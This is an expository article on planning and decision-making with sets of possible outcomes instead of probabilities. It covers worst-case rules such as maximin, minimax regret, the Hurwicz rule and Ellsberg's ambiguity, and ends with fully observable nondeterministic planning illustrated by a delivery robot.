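# Planning and Learning with Sets of Possible Outcomes Instead of Probabilities

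## What does it mean to model an environment without probabilities?

In planning and reinforcement learning, an *agent* is anything that picks actions, such as a robot or a trading program, and its *environment* is everything those actions affect. The agent observes something and acts, the environment changes and produces a new observation, and the agent acts again. Each round may bring a reward or a penalty. To plan ahead, the agent needs a model of its environment, which describes what can follow from each action. The most common models assign a probability to each possible consequence. A *non-stochastic* model leaves out those probabilities, and the simplest kind just lists what might happen next.

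The standard probabilistic model is the *Markov decision process*, or MDP. It has a set of states, a set of actions, and, for each state $s$ and action $a$, a known probability distribution $P(s' \mid s, a)$ over the next state $s'$. Every step has a cost, and the agent looks for the behaviour with the lowest expected total cost. Many papers use rewards instead, which are costs with the sign flipped. "Markov" refers to the assumption that, given the current state and action, the earlier history does not affect the probabilities. In an MDP the agent sees the state at every step.

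A *partially observable* Markov decision process, or POMDP, is a Markov decision process whose state is hidden from the agent. The agent gets only observations that depend on the state, such as noisy sensor readings. The model therefore also needs the probability of each observation in each state and a starting distribution over the states. With these, the agent can compute a *belief distribution* after every step. This is the probability of each hidden state given everything the agent has seen and done. If a robot sees a red door and two corridors have red doors, it might assign probability 0.7 to one corridor and 0.3 to the other, and its best next move can depend on those numbers.

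### Sets of outcomes

A *nondeterministic model* has states and actions but no probability distribution over outcomes. For each state $s$ and action $a$, it gives a set $T(s,a)$ of possible next states. *Acting, Planning, and Learning* (Ghallab, Nau and Traverso, 2024), a textbook on automated planning, gives the example of a vehicle in a harbour trying to park a container unloaded from a ship. Other crews are parking containers too, so nobody can predict which storage area will have room. The container may end up in the first area, the second area or a transit zone, and the set for "park" contains these three outcomes without probabilities. If $T(s,a)$ is empty, action $a$ is unavailable in state $s$.

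The nondeterminism here is a property of the model, though the harbour itself may be deterministic. Ghallab and colleagues compare this to how people think about random number generators. Many of these are deterministic programs, but the outcome depends on something the user does not know, so it is useful to treat several outcomes as possible.

Control engineers usually write the same kind of model in a second form,

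$$x' = f(x, u, w), \qquad w \in W(x,u),$$

where $x$ is the current state, $u$ the action, $x'$ the next state and $w$ a disturbance, such as a gust of wind or an unexpected load. The agent knows the function $f$ and the set $W(x,u)$. It does not know which $w$ it will get. The traditional name for whatever supplies $w$, or picks the next state out of $T(s,a)$, is *nature*.

Going from the second form to the first takes one line. As LaValle (2020), in *Model Definition*, shows, the agent can run through every disturbance in the set and collect the results:

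$$T(x,u) = \{\, f(x,u,w) : w \in W(x,u) \,\}.$$

In the other direction, a model with set-valued transitions becomes a disturbance model if we define the disturbance as the next state. *Robust Control of Set-Valued Discrete-Time Dynamical Systems* (Baras and Patel, 1998) uses this link to treat systems with set-valued transitions as models of nonlinear systems under persistent bounded noise. Adding a distribution over $w$ that depends only on the current state and action turns the model back into an MDP, in which the probability of reaching $x'$ is the total probability of the disturbances that lead there.

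The set form can lose differences in cost that the disturbance form keeps. Suppose a robot has to cross a river. It can use an old bridge, which costs 2 if the bridge holds and 1000 if the robot falls through, or take a detour, which costs 10 on a clear road and 14 on a busy one. If the states are "far bank" and "in the river", the set for the bridge is {far bank, in the river}. The set for the detour is {far bank}, which does not distinguish the cost of 10 from the cost of 14. The disturbance form does, because the cost can depend on $w$. To keep the difference in the set form, the modeller has to split "far bank" into two states, one for each road condition. LaValle therefore offers the set alone as a substitute only where the cost does not depend on nature's choice.

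Sensing can be modeled the same way. *Formulating the problem*, a section of LaValle's online textbook, describes a nondeterministic model that replaces a POMDP's probability for each reading with the set of readings that each situation could produce. An agent that cannot see the state then keeps track of a *possible-state set*, all the states consistent with what it has seen and done, instead of a belief distribution.

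### One policy for all of nature's choices

A *policy* is a rule that maps what the agent has seen to its next action. In a fully predictable world, a fixed list of actions is enough. When an action can have several results, the agent needs to check which one occurred before choosing its next action, so plans become conditional. *Deliberation with Nondeterministic Models* (2016), a chapter of an earlier planning textbook, attributes this change to predicting a set of states instead of a single state.

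With no probabilities there is no expected cost to minimise. The usual replacement is the *worst-case value* of a policy $\pi$, the result it guarantees whatever nature picks. With costs, over $N$ steps, this is

$$J(\pi) = \max_{w_0,\dots,w_{N-1}} \; \sum_{t=0}^{N-1} c(x_t, u_t, w_t),$$

where the policy produces each action $u_t$ from what the agent has seen by step $t$, and each $w_t$ ranges over its allowed set. (For infinite sets the maximum becomes a supremum.) The agent then looks for the policy with the smallest $J$. Other rules exist for choosing with only a set in hand, but this one is the default in most of the literature.

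The order of the two choices matters. The agent has to settle on one policy that works for every sequence of disturbances, which is far more demanding than having, for each sequence, some policy that would have worked. The robot should cross if the bridge is going to hold and take the detour if it is going to collapse. If it knew which would happen, its total would never exceed 14, but it has to leave before it finds out.

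An example from LaValle on the number line shows what a guarantee requires. The agent starts at 100 and can move two units left or right. Nature then adds $-1$, 0 or 1, so after one move to the left the agent is somewhere in {97, 98, 99}. If the goal is to stop anywhere in {−1, 0, 1}, the agent can guarantee success within 100 steps by always moving left, because each step covers between one and three units and so cannot jump over a target three points wide. If the goal is only {0}, no policy can guarantee success, since nature can always make the agent miss it. The original goal also can't be guaranteed if the agent moves only one unit while nature may add anything from $-2$ to 2, because nature's move can be larger than the agent's. But if each of nature's five moves has probability 1/5, the agent has some chance of reaching the goal, and there is again a sensible way to pursue it. Whether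 a problem is solvable can therefore depend on whether the model includes probabilities.

This set-up does not assume that the listed outcomes are equally likely, though people often read it that way. Ghallab and colleagues explicitly reject this reading because a uniform distribution is itself knowledge, which the agent in a nondeterministic model lacks. Assuming equal likelihood can also change the decision. Suppose a fall cost 20 instead of 1000. With even odds on each pair of outcomes, the bridge would cost 11 on average and the detour 12, so the robot should cross the bridge. If it plans for the worst case instead, the bridge costs 20 and the detour 14, so it should take the detour.

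A model without probabilities can treat nature as an adversary without assuming that nature is hostile. *On the Minimax Reachability of Target Sets and Target Tubes* (Bertsekas and Rhodes, 1971) describes nature as an active adversary that tries to keep the system away from its target, but it starts from the requirement that a policy succeed against every allowed sequence of disturbances. A policy meets that requirement exactly when it succeeds against an opponent who picks the most damaging sequence, so the opponent is a convenient way to do the calculation. The statistician Abraham Wald made the same distinction in *Statistical Decision Functions* (1950). He remarked that in a statistical problem "we can hardly say that Nature wishes to maximize" the experimenter's risk, though it is "perhaps not unreasonable" to behave as if it did.

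Models also differ in what nature's choice can depend on. In one version that LaValle describes, the robot and nature act at the same moment, so nature cannot respond to the robot's action. In another, nature sees the action first. Bertsekas and Rhodes have the two sides alternate, each knowing all earlier moves. The distinction doesn't affect the guarantee for a deterministic policy, because the maximum over nature's choices already covers whatever a well-informed opponent would pick. It can matter for a randomised policy. Suppose nature locks one of two doors and the agent flips a coin to decide which to try. The agent gets through half the time if nature has to lock a door before the flip, but never if nature can wait for the result. Anyone who claims a worst-case guarantee for a randomised policy therefore has to state whether nature can see the random outcome before choosing.

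In an MDP, the outcome probabilities may depend on the agent's action, but they do not change across trials, as LaValle (2020) points out in *Nondeterministic vs. Probabilistic Models*. A nondeterministic model does not restrict how outcomes are selected from the set, so they may follow a pattern or depend on everything that has happened so far. The bridge may hold a thousand times and give way on the next crossing. The thousand successes do not shrink the set unless the modeller adds an assumption that lets them count as evidence.

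### The bridge and the detour

With the original costs, the robot compares the worst cases and takes the detour, because the bridge can cost 1000 and the detour can cost at most 14.

Now give the robot a probability $p$ of falling. The expected cost of the bridge is

$$2(1-p) + 1000p = 2 + 998p.$$

At $p = 0.001$ this comes to 2.998, well below the detour's lowest cost, so a robot that minimises expected cost crosses the bridge. If the detour costs 10, the two routes have equal expected cost when $2 + 998p = 10$, at $p \approx 0.008$. If it costs 14, they are equal at $p \approx 0.012$. The bridge therefore has the lower expected cost below 0.008, whatever the traffic, and the detour does above 0.012. Between these values, the better route depends on how often the road is busy.

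The worst-case choice would stay the same if $p$ were one in a billion, or if a fall cost 15, as long as a fall stayed on the list of possible outcomes. It would change if the fall were removed from the list, because the bridge would then cost 2 for certain. The expected-cost choice depends on whether $p$ is nearer to 0.001 or 0.02, and a robot with no crash statistics may have a hard time telling those apart. A thousand safe crossings in a row would be unsurprising at 0.001 and nearly impossible at 0.02, but ten would be likely at either value and so give almost no evidence.

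LaValle works through a similar case with three actions and three possible moves by nature. The first action has the lowest worst-case cost, 1. Under probabilities of 1/5, 1/5 and 3/5, the second action is best, with an expected cost of $-1$. Under probabilities of 1/10, 4/5 and 1/10, the first action is best again. LaValle concludes that statistically valid probabilities allow better-informed decisions, that the nondeterministic model may be more suitable when no such probabilities are available, and that it is dangerous to assume equal likelihood when data is lacking.

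If the true fall probability is 0.001, the worst-case robot's caution makes it spend at least 10 per trip when it could have spent about 3. *Approximate Information States for Worst-Case Control and Learning in Uncertain Systems* (Dave, Venkatesh and Malikopoulos, 2023) describes the general trade-off, in which the agent gives up average performance over many runs in exchange for a guarantee on each run.

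### Three things called non-stochastic

The literature uses "non-stochastic", "worst-case" and "adversarial" for at least three different situations, and results about one often do not carry over to the others.

So far the agent has had a *set of outcomes*. The bridge holds or it does not, and that is all the robot knows.

An agent can also model its environment with a *set of distributions*. For example, an engineer who has inspected the bridge might say that the chance of a fall is between 0 and 0.01 but decline to give an exact number. The outcome is still random, but the agent doesn't know the exact odds. It can use the worst expected cost over the range, which for the bridge is $2 + 998 \times 0.01 = 11.98$. That is less than the detour's 14, so the cautious robot now crosses the bridge. Theorists call a set of distributions a *credal set* when it is closed and convex (it contains its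 limit points and every mixture of its members). An MDP whose transition probabilities are known only to lie in a given set is a *robust MDP*.

A set of outcomes is the extreme case of this. If the chance of a fall can be anything from 0 to 1, the worst expected cost is 1000, as before. In general, when every distribution over the outcomes is allowed, the worst expected cost equals the cost of the worst outcome, because an average cannot exceed the worst case and one of the allowed distributions puts all its weight on that outcome.

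The remaining situation is an *arbitrary sequence chosen over time*. Suppose the robot makes the trip a thousand times, the detour always costs 14, and each fall costs 1000 in rescue and repairs, after which the robot carries on. The bridge's behaviour need not follow any fixed distribution, known or unknown, or be related from one day to the next, and the robot learns only from what it sees. Comparing worst-case totals is not much use to a learner here, because the bridge fails every time in the worst sequence, so the robot would never try it. Learning theorists usually compare the agent's total with a benchmark instead, often the total for the best single action in hindsight. The agent's *cumulative regret* is how much worse its total is than the benchmark. With 12 falls in the thousand trips, crossing every day would have cost 13,976 and the detour 14,000, so crossing is the benchmark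 action. With 13 falls, crossing would have cost 14,974, so the detour is the benchmark action. The threshold of 0.012 appears again here as the frequency of falls in a finished record, although the problem involves no probabilities.

A robot can have low regret even if it has fallen into the river a dozen times. That is acceptable if the robot can carry on after a fall, but regret does not measure whether it can.

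### Where the idea came from

Wald brought the worst-case rule into statistics. According to his book *Statistical Decision Functions*, he outlined a general theory in 1939 and recognised its connection with game theory in 1945. A statistician picks a procedure, nature picks the true distribution of the data, and the *risk* is the expected loss plus the expected cost of gathering the data. A *minimax solution* is a procedure whose largest possible risk is as small as it can be. Wald thought this rule reasonable when no prior distribution over the candidate distributions exists or when the experimenter does not know it. He had shown in an earlier article with the same title (Wald, 1949) that minimax solutions exist under rather weak conditions. In today's terms, Wald's problem has a set of distributions, because the data are still random after nature chooses.

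Control theory contributed models with no randomness. *Minimax controls for uncertain systems* (Witsenhausen, 1966), an MIT report for NASA, applied the minimax approach to systems that evolve over time. Bertsekas's MIT thesis, *Control of uncertain systems with a set-membership description of the uncertainty* (1971), followed, along with a paper he wrote with Rhodes the same year. Bertsekas and Rhodes asked when a controller can force a system into a target region at a set time, or keep it inside a moving "tube" of acceptable states throughout, given only bounds on the disturbances. They had in mind chemical plants that must stay away from a critical region and spacecraft re-entering the atmosphere. They used sets because bounds are sometimes easier to obtain than probabilities and because some tolerances must hold with certainty. *Sufficiently informative functions and the minimax feedback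 control of uncertain dynamic systems* (Bertsekas and Rhodes, 1973) recast optimal control under set-bounded uncertainty as a sequence of minimax problems and proposed dynamic programming, which works backwards from the final step, as the general method for solving them.

Roboticists came to the same models because real robots move and sense imprecisely. In the planning problem that LaValle describes, a robot told to head in some direction actually moves in a direction within a fixed interval around it, so its possible future positions spread out in a cone, and the error in its position sensor lies within a disc. LaValle credits the roboticist Michael Erdmann with the terms "nondeterministic" and "probabilistic" for the two kinds of model, and notes that some authors prefer "possibilistic" for the former, though it looks a lot like "probabilistic". Researchers in AI planning extended their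 older models, in which each action had exactly one result, by letting the transition function return a set of states. Many of their problems have no costs, only a goal, and a solution is a policy that reaches the goal whichever outcomes occur.

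## Which rule should an agent use when it has only a set?

Suppose an agent must choose once between two options, knowing only that the world is in one of two states. A state here is something the agent doesn't control, such as whether the bridge will hold. Option A gives a reward of 10 in state 1 and 0 in state 2, while option B gives a reward of 1 in either state. An agent that plans for the worst case takes B. Many people would take A, and the list of outcomes doesn't show that they are wrong. The agent needs a rule for choosing an option based on the list, and the usual rules lead to different choices even in this small problem.

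### Four rules for one choice

Write $u(a,s)$ for the payoff of option $a$ in state $s$. *Maximin* is the worst-case rule stated for payoffs. The agent picks the option whose smallest payoff is largest:

$$\max_a \min_s u(a,s).$$

A guarantees 0 and B guarantees 1, so the agent takes B.

*Minimax regret* compares each option with what the agent could have had. The regret of an option in a state is the gap between its payoff and the best payoff that any available option gives in that state:

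$$r(a,s) = \max_b u(b,s) - u(a,s).$$

The agent picks the option whose largest regret is smallest. A has regrets of 0 and 1, and B has regrets of 9 and 0, so the agent takes A. (This is regret for a single choice, unlike a learner's cumulative regret.)

The *Hurwicz rule* scores each option by a weighted average of its best and worst payoffs,

$$H_\alpha(a) = \alpha \max_s u(a,s) + (1-\alpha)\min_s u(a,s),$$

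with a weight $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. A scores $10\alpha$ and B scores 1, so the agent takes A whenever $\alpha$ is above 0.1. At $\alpha = 0$ the rule is maximin. *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* (2020), an essay on a philosophy blog, traces the rule to a three-page note from February 1951 by the economist Leonid Hurwicz, who had in mind evidence too sparse to support any probabilities. The same sparse evidence gives no guidance about $\alpha$, which the agent or its designer has to supply.

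*Dominance* is a more modest rule, under which the agent discards an option if another does at least as well in every state and better in at least one. A does better in state 1 and B does better in state 2, so the agent discards neither and still has to choose. *Decision-Making Under Ignorance with Implications for Social Choice* (Maskin, 1979) also lists a weaker form, which discards an option only if another does better in every state. When no policy can guarantee the goal, planners apply dominance to whole policies and call those that remain best-effort policies.

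*The Harsanyi-Rawls Debate* (2021) lists maximin, minimax regret (which it credits to the statistician Leonard Savage), the Hurwicz rule and Laplace's *principle of insufficient reason* among the standard criteria for such problems. Laplace's principle treats all states as equally likely, so it reintroduces probabilities, and these depend on how the modeller divides up the states. With two states, A is worth 5 on average and beats B. If the modeller splits state 2 into ten sub-cases with identical payoffs, A is worth 10/11 and loses to B, although the agent has learned nothing.

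### What each rule gives up

One way to choose between the rules is to list conditions that any sensible rule should meet and check which rules meet them. Milnor did this for the main rules in *Games Against Nature* (1951), and Maskin restates the results. One condition is that splitting a state into sub-cases with the same payoffs should not change the choice. Maskin thinks this condition best captures complete ignorance, and the principle of insufficient reason violates it.

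Another condition is that the labels on the states should not matter. Combined with the condition on splitting, it implies that an option with outcomes (0, 0, 10) in three states is as good as one with outcomes (0, 10, 10). The argument starts by comparing (0, 0, 10) with (10, 10, 0). Neither option distinguishes state 1 from state 2, so the agent can merge those states, which leaves (0, 10) against (10, 0). These differ only in their labels, so they are equally good, and so are the original options. Relabelling also turns (10, 10, 0) into (0, 10, 10), which is therefore as good as (0, 0, 10). Anything between those two, such as (0, 6, 10), is equally good too.

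This is a small case of a theorem of Hurwicz's, which *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* proves in simplified form. Under these conditions, plus consistent preferences and a weak form of dominance, two options with the same best and worst payoffs are equally good. But (0, 10, 10) dominates (0, 0, 10) even though their best and worst payoffs are the same, so, as the essay points out, anyone who accepts the other conditions has to give up full dominance.

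An agent can avoid this problem by discarding dominated options before applying maximin to the rest, but its indifference is then no longer transitive. For example, it is indifferent between (0, 0, 10) and (10, 10, 0), and between (10, 10, 0) and (0, 10, 10), yet it prefers (0, 10, 10) to (0, 0, 10). Maskin characterises another solution, *lexicographic maximin*, which breaks ties in the worst payoff by comparing the second worst, then the third worst, and so on. This rule respects dominance and ranks options consistently, but splitting a state can change the agent's choices.

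A condition about averaging separates maximin from the Hurwicz rule. If two options are both best, an option whose value in each state is the average of theirs should also be best. For example, the average of (0, 0, 10) and (0, 10, 0) is (0, 5, 5). The Hurwicz rule gives the first two a score of $10\alpha$ and the average only $5\alpha$, so it violates the condition for every $\alpha$ above zero. Maximin gives all three a score of 0. Maskin's statement of Milnor's theorems includes this condition among those that single out maximin, but not among those for the Hurwicz rule.

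Maximin has its own weakness, which is that adding the same bonus to every option in one state can change its choice. Suppose the agent is promised a bonus of 20 in state 2, whichever option it takes. A now pays (10, 20) and B pays (1, 21), so a maximin agent switches from B to A, although the difference between them in each state is unchanged. The agent can defend the switch, since it chose B to guard against state 2, which is no longer bad. Minimax regret avoids the issue because the bonus cancels in the subtraction.

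The trouble with minimax regret is that the choice between two options can depend on a third that the agent does not take. For example, we can add an option C that yields −5 in state 1 and 12 in state 2.

| Option | Payoff in state 1 | Payoff in state 2 | Largest regret without C | Largest regret with C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 1 | 12 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 9 | 11 |
| C | −5 | 12 | | 15 |

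Adding C to the list switches the agent's choice from A to B, even though the agent rejects C. A defender can reply that regret measures missed opportunities, and C creates a new opportunity in state 2 that A misses by more than B does. This reply is reasonable when the list of options is fixed and meaningful, but less convincing for a planner that generates candidate plans by search, because a useless extra candidate could change which of the others it chooses. Maximin avoids this problem because it scores each option independently of the others.

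*A Rational Decision Criterion, the Iterated Minimax Regret Criterion* (Nordbrock, 1974) proposes an iterated version of minimax regret that satisfies eight desirable properties, but only in problems that meet further conditions. None of the common criteria satisfies all eight.

### Ellsberg's urns

So far the agent has known nothing about the odds, but often it knows a little, and rules based only on payoffs cannot use that knowledge. *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (Ellsberg, 1961) gives an example. An urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown mix. Someone draws one ball, and a winning bet pays $100. Many people would rather bet on red than on black, but would rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow".

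No assignment of probabilities fits both preferences. The first requires red to be more likely than black, and the second requires the reverse, because yellow counts equally on both sides. The pattern also violates the *sure-thing principle*, under which a choice between two options should not depend on any state in which they pay the same. The principle is one of the postulates from which *The Foundations of Statistics* (Savage, 1972; first published in 1954) derives the maximisation of expected utility.

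The rules for sets of outcomes do not explain the pattern either. Every bet pays $0 at worst and $100 at best, so the agent is indifferent under maximin and the Hurwicz rule, and the largest regrets are also equal. Looking at the possible chances of winning helps, because anywhere from none to all of the 60 balls may be black.

| Bet | Lowest chance of winning | Highest chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
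| Red | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Black | 0 | 2/3 |
| Red or yellow | 1/3 | 1 |
| Black or yellow | 2/3 | 2/3 |

Someone who compares bets by their lowest possible chance of winning prefers red to black and "black or yellow" to "red or yellow", which is the common pattern. This rule is maximin applied to expected payoffs over a set of distributions.

Ellsberg did not recommend looking only at the worst distribution, because that would waste whatever evidence favours some distributions over others. His rule scores an option by

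$$\rho \cdot \text{(expected payoff under the best estimate)} + (1-\rho)\cdot \text{(lowest expected payoff)},$$

where $\rho$ is the agent's confidence in its best estimate. With a best estimate of one third for each colour and $\rho = 1/4$, the bet on black scores as if it had a 1/12 chance of winning, and "red or yellow" as if it had 5/12. The common pattern survives, but weakens as $\rho$ rises and disappears at $\rho = 1$.

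Ellsberg collected the responses informally and noted that some thoughtful people stood by them after seeing the conflict with the axioms, including Savage when Ellsberg last asked. Later experiments make the effect look less robust. *Ambiguity aversion and comparative ignorance* (Fox and Tversky, 1995) found that the dislike of unknown odds seems to disappear when people judge a bet without a clearer one beside it. *How Much Ambiguity Aversion?* (Binmore, Stewart and Voorhoeve) used an urn with 10 red balls and 20 black or white ones and found ambiguity aversion only as a secondary phenomenon. These results concern how people choose and leave open whether an agent with little evidence would be wise to choose in Ellsberg's way.

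### Axioms for the worst expected value

Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986; final version 1989), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, worked out exactly which preferences correspond to ranking options by their worst expected utility over a set of distributions. Their options are *acts*, which assign to each state a lottery with known odds. Mixing two acts half and half means mixing their lotteries that way in each state.

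Standard expected utility theory relies on an *independence* axiom, which says that if an agent prefers $f$ to $g$, it should still prefer $f$ after mixing both, in the same proportion, with any third act $h$. An urn with an unknown mix of red and black balls shows why an agent might violate this axiom. Let $f$ pay 10 if a ball drawn from the urn is red and $g$ pay 10 if it is black, and suppose the agent finds them equally good. Suppose we then mix each act half and half with $f$. Mixing $f$ with itself changes nothing. Mixing $g$ with $f$ means tossing a fair coin to decide which colour to bet on, which wins with probability 1/2 whatever is in the urn. Independence implies that the coin toss is exactly as good as betting on red, but an agent that dislikes unknown odds prefers the coin toss because the two bets hedge each other.

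Gilboa and Schmeidler replace independence with *certainty-independence*, which makes the same demand only when $h$ is constant, meaning that it gives the same lottery in every state. A constant act cannot hedge anything. If $c$ is its utility and $\lambda$ the weight on $f$, it passes straight through the minimum:

$$\min_{P \in C} E_P[\lambda\, u(f) + (1-\lambda)c] = \lambda \min_{P \in C} E_P[u(f)] + (1-\lambda)c.$$

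Mixing with a constant therefore rescales and shifts both acts in the same way and cannot reverse their order.

They add *uncertainty aversion*: if $f$ and $g$ are equally good, any mixture of them is at least as good as either. This resembles Milnor's averaging condition, which separated maximin from the Hurwicz rule. The remaining axioms are more familiar. Preferences form a complete and transitive ranking, they have no sudden jumps, and an act that is at least as good in every state is at least as good overall. The theorem states that preferences satisfy all of these exactly when there is a utility function $u$ and a closed, convex set $C$ of distributions such that the agent ranks acts by

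$$V(f) = \min_{P \in C} E_P[u(f)].$$

As long as the agent is not indifferent between everything, its preferences determine $C$ uniquely.

The set $C$ comes from a geometric argument. The axioms make the value of an act a concave function of its utilities across states, so for each point there is a flat surface that touches the function there and never falls below it. Certainty-independence and the dominance-like axiom ensure that the slopes of each surface are non-negative and sum to one, so they form a probability distribution. $C$ consists of these distributions and their mixtures and limits.

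The theorem does not specify how cautious an agent should be. The rule is ordinary expected utility if $C$ contains one distribution, and maximin over outcomes if $C$ contains every distribution. The theorem derives $C$ from preferences the agent already has, so it also does not specify where the set should come from. Gilboa and Schmeidler also interpret $C$ as the set of distributions that remain possible in a statistical problem, in which case their rule becomes Wald's minimax criterion. A further problem is how the agent should revise $C$ after an observation.

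Uncertainty aversion is the axiom most open to dispute. Ellsberg reported that a minority of people preferred the unknown odds, which violates the axiom. An agent designer who wants protection against bad surprises has a reason to adopt it, but this preference for caution does not follow from the mathematics.

### Does a worst-case choice amount to an extreme prior?

A Bayesian represents uncertainty by a single probability distribution, called a *prior* before any data arrive. Savage became one of the best-known defenders of this view, and his 1971 preface listed minimax rules among the "ill-founded" devices of statistics. LaValle (2020), in *Concerns Regarding the Nondeterministic Model*, illustrates the Bayesian objection with a friend who offers either 1 euro in cash or a cheque for 1,000 euros, which might bounce. A worst-case agent takes the 1 euro. A Bayesian would do that only if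 they thought the cheque was at least 99.9% likely to bounce, and the friend may be rich and reliable. LaValle adds that for virtually any worst-case decision one can work backwards to a prior that gives the same choice, and asks what could justify that prior.

The reconstruction works for options A and B. B has the higher expected payoff whenever state 1 has a probability below 0.1. Statisticians call a prior *least favourable* if it minimises the highest expected payoff the agent can achieve. Here every prior that gives state 1 a probability of at most 0.1 is least favourable, and B is a best choice under all of them.

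But not every worst-case choice has such a prior. Suppose an agent can bet on heads, bet on tails or take a sure 4, and a winning bet pays 10. Without randomising, maximin selects the sure 4. Yet whatever the probability of heads, one of the two bets has an expected payoff of at least 5, so no prior makes the sure 4 the best choice. If the agent may pick its bet at random, and nature cannot see the result, an even mixture of the two bets guarantees an expected payoff of 5 and is a best choice under even odds. LaValle's construction covers the case without randomising by letting nature move after the agent, so that the probabilities can depend on the action. Whichever bet the agent makes is then nearly certain to lose, which is not a sensible belief about an ordinary coin.

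The reconstruction also fails when the agent makes several choices. Given a choice between 1 euro and a ticket that pays 1,000 euros if the cheque bounces, the agent again takes the 1 euro when it considers this offer alone. A Bayesian would do so only if the chance of bouncing were at most 0.1%. No single prior fits both this choice and the earlier one, so the agent is not acting on a belief that the cheque will bounce. Ellsberg likewise argues that under his rule, the weights that describe a person's choices change with the payoffs and so cannot be the person's beliefs. He calls this attitude conservatism rather than pessimism.

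A Bayesian may object that by taking cash twice, the agent ends up with 2 euros, when the cheque and the ticket together would have paid 1,000 for certain. A worst-case agent that treats both offers as one decision takes the cheque and the ticket, but one that decides on the first offer before learning of the second can miss out on 998 euros. Worst-case planning therefore works better when the agent chooses a policy for the whole problem, though no agent can plan for offers that its model leaves out.

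Ellsberg also imagines a critic who asks why the agent counts the worst possibilities twice, when its best estimate of the odds already includes them. His cautious decision-maker replies that the estimate rests on very little evidence, and that when the stakes are high, it makes sense to favour options whose expected payoff does not depend much on which reasonable distribution is correct. This answers the critic when the agent has little evidence, but it does not justify ignoring the evidence the agent does have. In LaValle's example of the rich friend, if the agent can say that the cheque has at most a 5% chance of bouncing, its worst expected payoff is 950 euros, and it should take the cheque.

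### One unlikely outcome

Harsanyi (1975) makes a related objection in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?*, which argues against the philosopher John Rawls's book *A Theory of Justice*. In Rawls's theory, people use maximin to choose the principles of their society without knowing what place they will have in it. Harsanyi imagines a New Yorker with two job offers, a dull and badly paid one at home and an excellent one in Chicago that requires a flight. Because the plane might crash, maximin selects the dull job, however unlikely a crash is and however much better the Chicago job would be. By the same reasoning, Harsanyi says, nobody could ever drive over a bridge, because "after all, it might collapse".

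He calls the fault a failure of continuity. As the probability of a crash shrinks towards zero, its influence on the decision should shrink too, but under maximin it stays the same. The other rules that use only a set of outcomes share this fault. In the earlier bridge example, the bridge costs 2 or 1,000 and the detour costs 10 or 14. The bridge's largest regret is 990 and the detour's is 12, so minimax regret also selects the detour. The Hurwicz rule selects the bridge only if the weight on the best case is above about 0.992. These results are the same however unlikely a collapse is.

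Harsanyi's example depends on the traveller knowing that a crash is very unlikely. Someone who knows that can put an upper bound on the risk, as the engineer did for the bridge. Suppose the Chicago job is worth 10, the New York job 1 and death −1,000,000, and let $q$ be the highest crash probability the traveller considers possible. The worst expected value of going to Chicago is

$$10(1-q) - 1{,}000{,}000\,q,$$

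which exceeds 1 as long as $q$ is below about nine in a million. The influence of a crash now shrinks smoothly with $q$, as Harsanyi wanted. The calculation is only as good as the upper bound.

The example also assumes that someone who stays in New York has no chance of dying soon, as Harsanyi acknowledges. If the list of possible outcomes includes a fatal accident in New York, both jobs have the same worst outcome and maximin ranks them equally. An exhaustive list can therefore leave a maximin agent indifferent between options whose other outcomes differ greatly.

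Harsanyi argues that maximin sometimes leads to reasonable decisions, but only when maximising expected utility would do about as well. When the two differ substantially, he holds that expected utility always gives the reasonable answer. His examples support this when the agent has a usable estimate of the odds, but they do not show which estimate to use when the evidence fits both a one-in-a-million chance and a one-in-a-hundred chance and the decision depends on which is right.

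## How does an agent that sees the state plan for every outcome?

*Fully observable nondeterministic* (FOND) planning is the simplest problem in which an agent needs a policy for a whole sequence of choices. The agent sees the current state and knows the sets $T(s,a)$ of possible next states, and some states are goals. In the basic version, actions have no costs, so a run succeeds if it reaches a goal state and fails otherwise.

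Take a delivery robot at the loading dock of a building, with a parcel for an office upstairs.

| State | Action | Possible next states |
|---|---|---|
| Dock | drive up the icy ramp | Lobby, Ditch |
| Dock | wait | Dock |
| Lobby | ask the guard | Stairs, Office |
| Lobby | enter the lift | Lift |
| Stairs | climb | Office |
| Stairs | go back | Lobby |
| Lift | press the button | Lift, Office |

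The robot's goal is to reach the office. It cannot get out of the ditch. The guard either escorts the robot to the office or points it to the stairs. Pressing the lift button may do nothing.

### Weak, strong and strong cyclic policies

*Weak, Strong, and Strong Cyclic Planning via Symbolic Model Checking* (Cimatti, Pistore and colleagues, 2003) formally defines three standards of success that planners use. Under a *weak* policy, at least one sequence of outcomes leads to the goal. A *strong* policy reaches the goal whatever outcomes occur. A *strong cyclic* policy works by trial and error and may revisit the same states, but it never enters a state from which it can no longer reach the goal.

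From the lobby, the robot has a strong policy, which is to ask the guard and, if it ends up at the stairs, climb them. From the lift, it can press the button until the lift moves. That policy is strong cyclic but not strong, since the lift might never move. From the dock, the robot can only try the ramp, which might not work, so its policy is weak.

A strong policy also limits the number of steps needed to reach the goal. Suppose a policy picks its action from the current state alone, and some run visits the same state twice before reaching the goal. The outcomes between the two visits could then repeat forever, so the policy would not be strong. A strong policy of this kind therefore never returns to a state, and in a model with six states it reaches the goal in at most five steps.

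A strong cyclic policy has no such limit, and it needs an extra assumption about nature. The usual assumption is *fairness*, which means that if the agent takes the same action in the same state infinitely often, each possible outcome occurs infinitely often. The lift then cannot stay where it is forever while the robot keeps pressing the button. Fairness also applies to bad outcomes, so a robot that drove up the icy ramp every day would eventually land in the ditch.

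*Stochastic Fairness and Language-Theoretic Fairness in Planning on Nondeterministic Domains* (Aminof, De Giacomo and Rubin, 2019) compares this with another version of fairness, in which each outcome has an unknown probability above zero. When the task is to reach a goal, the two versions agree for policies that need only finite memory. Such a policy succeeds on every fair run exactly when it succeeds with probability 1, whatever the nonzero probabilities are. Assuming fairness therefore restores a little of the information about probabilities that the modeller left out, and the assumption can be false, as when the lift's motor has burnt out and the robot presses the button forever.

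A modeller may trust only some actions in this way. *Flexible FOND Planning with Explicit Fairness Assumptions* (2021) describes a form of planning in which the modeller declares which actions are fair, and the outcomes of the rest may be adversarial. In one of its examples, the only available policy takes action $a$ in the first state and action $b$ in the others. This policy solves the problem if $b$ is fair and $a$ is adversarial, but not the other way round. For the delivery robot, the modeller could reasonably call the lift button fair and the ramp adversarial.

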